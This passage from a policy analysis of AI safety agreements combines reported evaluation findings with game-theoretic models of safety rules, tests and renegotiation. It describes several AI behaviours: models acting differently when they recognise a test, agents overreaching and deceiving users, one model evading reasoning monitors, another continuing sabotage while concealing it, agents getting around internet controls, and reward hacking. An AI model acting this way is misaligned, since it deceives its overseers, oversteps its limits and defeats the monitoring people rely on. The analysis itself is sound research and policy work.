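A model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour as a result. Opus 4.6 might also have refused in a real case, for the reasons it gave. But an auditor who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether it would have, and a rule that rewards labs for good test results gives the labs no reason to find out.

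If a new model misbehaves less often in tests than its predecessor, the cause could be better training or a better ability to recognise when it is being tested.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, and the models could not reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use. This is better evidence of good behaviour than the same result from an obviously artificial test.

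A model trained to behave well in deployment may still do harm if it mistakes a real environment for a simulation. Anthropic describes four incidents in which an evaluation partner told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they reached real systems.

Such incidents appear to be uncommon. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. These cases show that the problem occurs outside deliberate tests of misconduct, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks went well and how many failures went unnoticed.

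A model that passes every safety test can still break the rules in use. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a violation, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its true violation rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.1 percent, which would mean 1,000 violations a day for a model that handles a million similar tasks a day. The limit doesn't hold if real tasks differ from the tests. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that seeing no failures in its evaluations does not prove the model reliable in other settings.

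### What monitors can see

If tests cannot establish how a model will behave, an agreement could require labs to monitor it in use. The simplest monitors read a model's outputs and its written reasoning. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic acknowledged that one of its monitors would probably have missed the misconduct, because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look justified.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning to become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Tools that translate this activity into text already support some of Anthropic's production monitors,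 but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

The team has also moved away from its older goal of fully explaining a model's mechanisms, which proved difficult. According to Smith, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. An agreement could reasonably require internal monitoring as an extra check and a way to investigate incidents, but it could not yet require an inspector to certify a model's safety by examining its internals.

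### When the next model arrives

Developers replace their models every few months, and a safety result for one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. These findings can both be true because a model can improve on average while one kind of misconduct becomes more common.

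Monitoring written reasoning is also a less dependable safeguard with Astra. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, the results indicated that it could sometimes control its written reasoning well enough to get past the company's monitors. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in apparently ordinary text, and it thinks the risk may be limited mainly to tasks that need little reasoning. Still, a rule requiring labs to monitor written reasoning would give less protection with Astra than the same rule would have given with Sol.

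Anthropic's models show a similar split. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5. The model did not begin sabotage on its own, but when AISI placed it in the middle of sabotage, it continued at twice the rate of earlier models and usually tried to conceal what it was doing. An audit that tested only for spontaneous sabotage would have missed this change.

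A certificate for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next. An agreement could make certificates expire when a developer releases a new model or trains the old one further. But auditors would then have little time, because a thorough investigation can take as long as the gap between releases. For example, AISI published its analysis of the July incident in late October.

### Rules that depend less on what a model learns

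Some measures have more predictable effects because they change what a model can learn or reach. Jose and Stastny also trained their model on a version of the coding tasks with the loopholes closed. The model could not gain from cheating, did not learn to cheat, and showed no comparable rise in misconduct. This held across repeated runs, so the clearest result in their study favours a simple rule that developers fix the flaws in training tasks. Developers would have few problems with reward hacking if they knew of every loophole, but finding them all is difficult.

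A requirement to filter training data is another rule on inputs. AISI tested filtering as a safeguard for biological AI models that anyone can download, and found that removing selected data before the initial training was effective without damaging much else. Further training by a user might undo the protection, so an agreement that relied on filtering would also need a rule about who can modify the model.

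Limits on access do not depend on a model's good intentions, because an agent without credentials or a network connection cannot reach an outside system, whatever it has learned about right and wrong. Kumari points out that if the agent has both, an instruction to stay away is not enough. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated GPT-6 Astra more strictly, encrypted its stored versions and monitored its use of tools after the model reached a high level of cyber capability. Nvidia has proposed a hardware monitor that runs separately from the agent and its host software, so that the agent cannot simply override it.

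Barriers can still fail. In July, OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. Configuration errors gave internet access to Claude and Meta's Muse Spark. But inspectors can test a barrier by trying to break it, and engineers can repair the weaknesses the inspectors find. A barrier will probably hold less well against a more capable model, so inspectors would have to repeat the test for each new model.

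Checking compliance with a compute limit depends even less on how a model generalises. Inspectors can do it by counting chips and measuring training runs, without judging whether a model is honest. But the limit doesn't make the resulting model well behaved, and better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same compute. Negotiators who choose such a rule can be more confident that labs are complying, but they still have to estimate how dangerous models trained below the limit could be.

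## Modelling a rule whose effect is unknown

Experiments on trained AI models measure how one method changed one system. A game-theoretic model needs a full "safety technology", a function that gives the reduction in risk for any amount of care, delay or compliance. The main race models all assume this function rather than derive it from evidence about how AI systems behave.

### Where the assumption enters

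In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, safety measures work by definition, because the safety level a team picks is the probability that its AI is safe. A team willing to go slowly enough can always build a safe system, so the model cannot represent a lab that takes every known precaution and fails anyway. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise assume that resources devoted to safety lower the risk.

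Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot invest in safety, since the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever they do. The modellers also choose, without data to support either option, whether the hazard above the threshold jumps to a constant level or rises in a straight line from zero. This choice matters when safety progress is nearly as fast as the firms' top speed. With a jump, both of the cutoffs described earlier shrink towards zero, so almost any hazard rules out permanent racing. With a straight-line rise, the cutoffs stay above zero and racing can remain an equilibrium, because racing firms then get only slightly above the threshold.

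Tan assumes that after *τ* years of safety research, AGI is aligned with probability 1 − exp(−*kτ*), where *k* is the learning rate. Five years of research give a 63 percent chance of alignment at *k* = 0.2 and a 22 percent chance at *k* = 0.05. With the investment cost of 10 and disaster loss of 100 used earlier, and a payoff of zero for the loser, states rush to deploy once AGI is worth about 16 at the faster rate and 45 at the slower one. Deployment has a positive expected payoff only when AGI is worth more than 74 and 397, respectively. Slower learning therefore raises the value at which states rush, but it makes the suicide region between the two thresholds about six times as wide.

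In Gan's model of a race between labs, each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He fits this figure to the AI Futures Project's judgment that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan applies the 40 percent to a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff during which compute stops growing, and says that this mapping is an assumption. The pause itself adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, so to reach 40 percent overall, the year of research has to cut the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which requires a reduction of 8.3 percent a month.

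The yield depends heavily on the forecasters' figure. If they had said 60 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would have put it at about 3.6 percent a month, less than half the yield at 40 percent. If their figure were above about 49 percent, no reward for arriving early would make the labs settle on the 50 percent research share that Gan assumes for the race.

Gan's simulations of agreements between countries use the same yield for the leader and half of it for the follower. The main version assumes that the danger ends for everyone when the first country completes its takeoff. Under this assumption, a 24-month mutual pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. If each country's programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes, the probability with the same pause is 79 percent.

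### When safety research works less well

Gan reports what happens in the three-lab race when the yield changes and everything else stays fixed:

| Yield relative to baseline | Risk after the 12-month pause | Compute for research when racing | Racing risk | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 60% | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 | 25% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
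| 1.5 | 15% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 6% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

At three quarters of the baseline yield, racing carries a risk of 89 percent instead of 75 percent. Most of the increase comes directly from weaker protection, since the risk would be 86 percent even if the labs kept their old speed. The rest comes from the labs moving as much compute into research as the model allows, because each month of delay now adds less safety at their old speed. When the yield rises instead, labs also speed up, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement.

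At half the baseline yield, Gan's search finds no equilibrium in which all labs behave alike. At zero yield, the argument for pacing reverses because delay adds no knowledge but exposes the world to each dangerous model for longer, so neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same reasoning to technology in general, arguing that faster progress shortens the time spent at each risky level.

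In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates how particular rules change the probability of catastrophe if safety research does nothing. Holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the probability by 5.4 percentage points, and making labs do their research with models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points. But a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab later passes through the most dangerous capability levels more quickly. This result assumes that a fast capability gain is no more dangerous than the same gain made slowly.

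### What a test is worth

Suppose a disaster would lower each lab's payoff by 10 and has a 20 percent chance of happening, so each lab expects to lose 2. A safety rule lowers each lab's payoff by 1 and removes a fraction *e* of the risk. The rule reduces each lab's expected loss by 2*e*, so each lab gains from it only if *e* is above 0.5.

Now suppose that *e* is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The rule is then worth −0.8 or 0.8.

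```
Adopt without testing
     chance:  1/2  e = 0.9              ->   0.8
              1/2  e = 0.1              ->  -0.8    expected  0
Test first
     chance:  1/2  e = 0.9, so adopt    ->   0.8
              1/2  e = 0.1, so reject   ->   0      expected  0.4
```

Adopting the rule without testing it is worth nothing on average. A perfect test is worth 0.4 to each lab, before subtracting the cost of running it, because the labs can then keep the rule only if it works. If the test always passes a good rule but also passes a useless one half the time, its value falls to 0.2. AI models that behave better when they recognise a test could cause this kind of error.

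The value of testing also depends on the stakes. If a disaster lowers each lab's payoff by 100 instead of 10, the rule benefits the labs whenever *e* is above 0.05. Both possible values of *e* are above that threshold, so the labs should adopt the rule without waiting for a test. That conclusion fails if the rule might increase the risk, as the documents in Jose and Stastny's experiment increased misconduct. At *e* = −0.1, the rule would lower each lab's payoff by 3 in total, so labs still need to test rules that could increase the risk, even when the stakes are high.

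### Planning for the worst case

The example gives each value of *e* a probability of one half, but a negotiator may have no basis for that number and could use a range instead. If the chance that the rule works is between 30 and 70 percent, the rule's expected value is between −0.32 and 0.32. A cautious lab that judges each option by its worst expected result would reject the rule.

The same worst-case reasoning can support the rule if the size of the risk is also uncertain. Suppose the rule removes at least 20 percent of the risk. With a known risk of 20 percent, a lab loses 2 without the rule and at worst 2.6 with it. If the risk could be as high as 60 percent, the worst loss is 6 without the rule and 5.8 with it. Whether worst-case reasoning favours the rule therefore depends on which unknowns the modeller chooses to be pessimistic about.

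Gan applies worst-case reasoning to a regulator that promises to keep the hazard at or below a ceiling of about 1.6 percent a month per company and to delay no capability milestone by more than 12 months. The regulator must keep both promises at every productivity of safety research that it cannot rule out. Without safety knowledge, the hazard from keeping the final model in use would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. At baseline productivity, with all compute devoted to safety, this takes 17.2 months. The labs have 30 months, the usual 18 plus the permitted delay, so the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy if productivity is below 57 percent of the baseline.

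Gan also finds a policy under which both promises hold with productivity as low as 69 percent. Labs spend a year entirely on safety research and then follow their original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the original path needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69 percent productivity, this leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and get no services for the first 30 months. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the baseline, it could use a version of the policy that would reduce customers' loss to 4.1 percent. The regulator could compare that reduction with the cost of collecting better evidence about safety research.

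However, the guarantee depends on a lower limit on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, and on early safety work protecting later models. If half the knowledge from that early work became useless as capabilities grew, Gan's policy would require safety research to be more productive than the baseline.

Another approach is to make cautious assumptions about what a firm knows or wants. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a regulator and one firm that knows at least as much about a technology's dangers and may care less about the harm to others. The regulator caps how far the technology can advance by each date and moves the cap as its own evidence changes. They prove that no tax or other limit gives a better worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn. A firm that stays below the cap may be waiting for information about the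 danger, and that caution also benefits society. The earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) favours a fixed tax on research up to a hard quota, and finds that some policies that change over time can do extremely badly in the worst case for how the firm learns.

The regulator in *Technology Speed Limits* still needs its own estimate of the danger and a description of the evidence it expects to see. When Koh and Sanguanmoo add safety research, they represent it as a rate at which a dangerous technology becomes safe, so they again assume a safety technology. Their model also has no rival firm.

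### Effects that nobody has listed

Ranges and worst cases cover only the outcomes that someone has thought of. Games with unawareness allow players to overlook some possible outcomes. In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Halpern and Rêgo give each player a personal version of the game tree, which may lack branches that exist in the real one. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, use a family of trees, some more detailed than others. A player who sees something missing from their current tree can move to a more detailed one during play. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper do not require equilibrium, since players cannot have settled expectations about moves they have never imagined.

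This could represent a lab that adopts a training method without suspecting that it might teach a model to hide its misconduct. It also shows why a lab might keep quiet about such a failure. If an auditor asks about it, every other lab learns that it is possible and can demand a test. A duty to disclose unexpected failures would therefore add branches to the members' game trees as well as correct their probabilities.

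However, the modeller has to know the complete tree to draw the incomplete ones. Halpern and Rêgo also use a placeholder branch to represent a player's suspicion that something is missing, but the player still has to assign that branch a payoff. Suppose a lab is sure that *e* is 0.9, so the rule is worth 0.8, but suspects an unknown side effect that would lower the payoff by 5. The lab should adopt the rule only if it puts the chance of that side effect below 16 percent. Neither the 5 nor the probability comes from evidence. The Action Situation Language has the same limitation, because the modeller must give even a result called "unknown" a probability and a payoff.

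### Agreements that will need rewriting

If negotiators cannot foresee what a rule will do, they can agree to revise it later. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every circumstance. In Hart and Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), a buyer and a seller can both observe facts that a court could not verify, so their contract cannot depend on those facts. They renegotiate once they learn the facts. Before then, both invest too little because each expects the other to capture part of the gain from its investments.

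Safety tests are an investment of this kind. In the earlier example, a perfect test is worth 0.4 to each of two labs. If it costs 0.6, the labs gain from it together, but neither would pay for it alone, because a lab that ran the test and then renegotiated the rule on equal terms would get back only 0.4. The labs can solve this by agreeing at the start to share the cost, since they can easily verify the bill for a test even when they can't easily verify what the result means.

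The limits of renegotiation matter more for AI than for ordinary trade. A lab that has pulled ahead by the time of the talks has less reason to accept a stricter rule. After a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to renegotiate. Models of incomplete contracts also usually assume that the parties can estimate their future payoffs, even if they cannot describe the circumstances in advance.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the same theory to AI systems in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They compare the reward used to train a system to an incomplete contract, since designers cannot write down everything they want. They argue that AI systems will need some equivalent of the courts and social norms that fill the gaps in human contracts. A clause that requires a training method is therefore incomplete in two ways, because the developers have not foreseen every situation their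 agreement needs to cover and the training has not specified the right behaviour in every situation the model will meet.

### Estimating payoffs by simulation

Researchers can also estimate the payoffs by running a simulation for each combination of strategies and solving the resulting game. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* tests this on nine farming households in the Amu Darya basin in Central Asia, where upstream irrigation takes water from farms and fisheries downstream. All versions of the simulation use the same model of water, crops and fish over 100 years, but they differ in how the farmers make decisions.

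When experts specified the farming payoffs and a solver found the equilibrium, all but three upstream households were in debt by about the tenth year. A tax on water use kept every household solvent. When a language model wrote the game and chose the moves, it usually reduced the farmers' options to "high" and "low" irrigation. The farmers kept planting fields they could not afford, and the downstream debts became much worse. Farmers following simple programmed rules sustained the community without the tax, although less equally. The choice of method could therefore change the conclusion about whether the region needed a tax.

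The prompts were unreliable too. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B played the farmers in the game written by a language model, the poorest household ended with a debt of 278 if the prompt asked for balanced behaviour and 3,122 if it asked for altruism.

The irrigation study could use known relationships between water, crops and fish. A researcher simulating AI developers has no comparable model of how safety work changes the danger, and would have to supply one. Experiments on trained models could provide some of the numbers, such as how much a method reduces cheating, but the researcher would still have to convert a cheating rate into a probability of disaster.

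### Checking inputs or judging outcomes

An agreement can limit what labs do or the danger that results. Limits on inputs such as compute are easier to verify but less closely tied to safety. Gan compares several rules of both kinds and adjusts them to ten versions of the safety technology, which differ in features such as how the hazard grows and how well safety knowledge lasts.

| Rule | What inspectors have to observe | Change in catastrophe probability across the ten versions |
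|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | How labs classify their compute | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
| Pause with more safety research | That capability research has stopped and the freed compute goes to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Older models for AI research | Which model the researchers use | From a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | The hazard itself | From a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall |

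The ceiling is the only rule in the table that directly limits danger, yet it can increase the total risk. It slows labs late in the takeoff, when their models are already dangerous, and the extra months of exposure can add more risk than the labs' learning removes. Even a ceiling that always holds gives a weak guarantee. At the level Gan uses, 30 months of exposure would allow a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. His simulated policies have a much lower probability only because they stay well below the ceiling for most of the period.

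The two kinds of rule also differ in what happens if safety research is less productive than expected. A fixed division of compute leaves development dates unchanged but raises the risk, while a hazard ceiling holds the monthly risk constant but lengthens the delay. Gan's ceiling delays development by 12 months at baseline productivity, 25 months at half that and 52 months at a quarter. If a rival country needs a year to catch up, the leading country would probably abandon the ceiling before that happened.

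A hazard is also hard to check against events. A lab with a true hazard of 1 percent a month has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and a lab at 3 percent a month still has a 70 percent chance. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a lab has kept to a 1 percent ceiling, so inspectors have to rely on assessors' judgment.

Some input rules need judgment as well. Inspectors can detect large computing clusters and tell training from ordinary use, but Gan notes that they would find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. A lab that has to spend a quarter of its compute on safety has an incentive to count borderline work as safety research. The easiest limits to verify, such as a cap on total training compute, don't require inspectors to know what the work is for, but they also do the least to direct effort towards safety.

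### Who decides when the evidence is disputed

A review clause lets the labs adopt a rule now and change it when they know more. The rule discussed earlier is worth 0.8 if it works and −0.8 if it does not. If the labs think it is 70 percent likely to work, adopting it permanently is worth 0.32. If a perfect test takes a quarter of the agreement's life, and gains and losses build up evenly over time, testing the rule first and adopting it only if it passes is worth 0.42, because a good rule then protects the labs for only three quarters of the time. Adopting the rule immediately and repealing it if it fails the test is worth 0.50.

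The last figure assumes that the members accept the test result. If the rule lapses unless everyone renews it, a lab that wants to race can end it by disputing the evidence. If the rule continues unless everyone votes to repeal it, a lab can keep a useless rule in force because it handicaps a rival. The default, meaning whether the rule lapses or continues when members disagree, is therefore one of the most important terms to specify in the agreement.

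People can also disagree in good faith about whether to keep the rule, because they count different losses. If the labs consider only their own losses, they should keep the rule when it is more than 50 percent likely to work. If a disaster would also cause the public a further loss of 10 for each lab, a regulator that counts this loss too should keep the rule when it is more than about 19 percent likely to work. If the evidence puts the chance at 30 percent, the labs would drop the rule and the regulator would keep it, even though they agree on the evidence.

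The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk limit ideal, partly because it would reward companies for using safer algorithms even if these were ten times less efficient. But it warns that risk assessment is subjective, which makes this approach more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Leaving the decision to the labs would create a conflict of interest, since each would be judging a rule that limits its own profits.

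Negotiators could reduce disputes by choosing the tests, the pass mark and the arbiter before anyone knows which lab the result will favour. Koh and Sanguanmoo give some support for this by proving that only one policy both has the best worst-case guarantee and is one the regulator would never later want to replace. That policy is a cap that changes with the evidence in a specified way. However, their model has a single regulator who interprets the evidence, whereas rival states would have to agree on who interprets it. Fixing the tests years ahead also gives labs time to train models that pass them. An agreement might therefore fix the arbiter and the voting rule but let the arbiter choose new tests.

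### What survives a wrong assumption

One can object that these models mislead by turning guesses into precise figures. Gan's common rule produces a 6 percent risk after 69 months, and readers may remember those numbers and forget that the safety yield came from a forecaster's worked example. A government could also justify a rule it already wanted by choosing a yield that makes the rule look good.

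Modellers can reply that the comparisons matter more than the figures, and Gan's checks lend this some support. Across yields from three quarters to twice the baseline, the risk is 44 to 89 percent under racing and at most 7.4 percent under the common rule. When he varies other inputs one at a time, removing the contest for the prize closes 69 to 96 percent of the gap between the two. The direction also holds when the full-speed takeoff lasts 9 or 36 months instead of 18.

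Some of these checks could not have failed. Changing the assumed returns to safety compute leaves every number in the race unchanged, because Gan refits the yield each time and the labs cannot change their safety share. Gan also assumes throughout that range that safety research works. The common rule loses its advantage at zero yield, when the labs would no longer choose to slow down together. Comparing the rules across ten safety technologies is a harder test, and two of the four rules in the table fail it because they raise the risk in some versions.

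The models are more reliable about incentives than about safety. If being first brings a large prize, a lab has a reason to hurry whether or not safety research is productive. Whether slowing down makes the world safer depends on how effectively safety work reduces risk, which game theory cannot determine.

Binding every lab to the same rule, as is usually advised, removes the advantage of ignoring it. But if the rule is harmful, this also spreads the harm to every lab and leaves no lab without the rule for comparison. An agreement could instead bind all members to the same compute limit, which inspectors can check, while assigning them different training methods for a trial period. The labs would probably complain that the burdens were unequal, but the trial would produce evidence about *e* that no uniform rule could provide.
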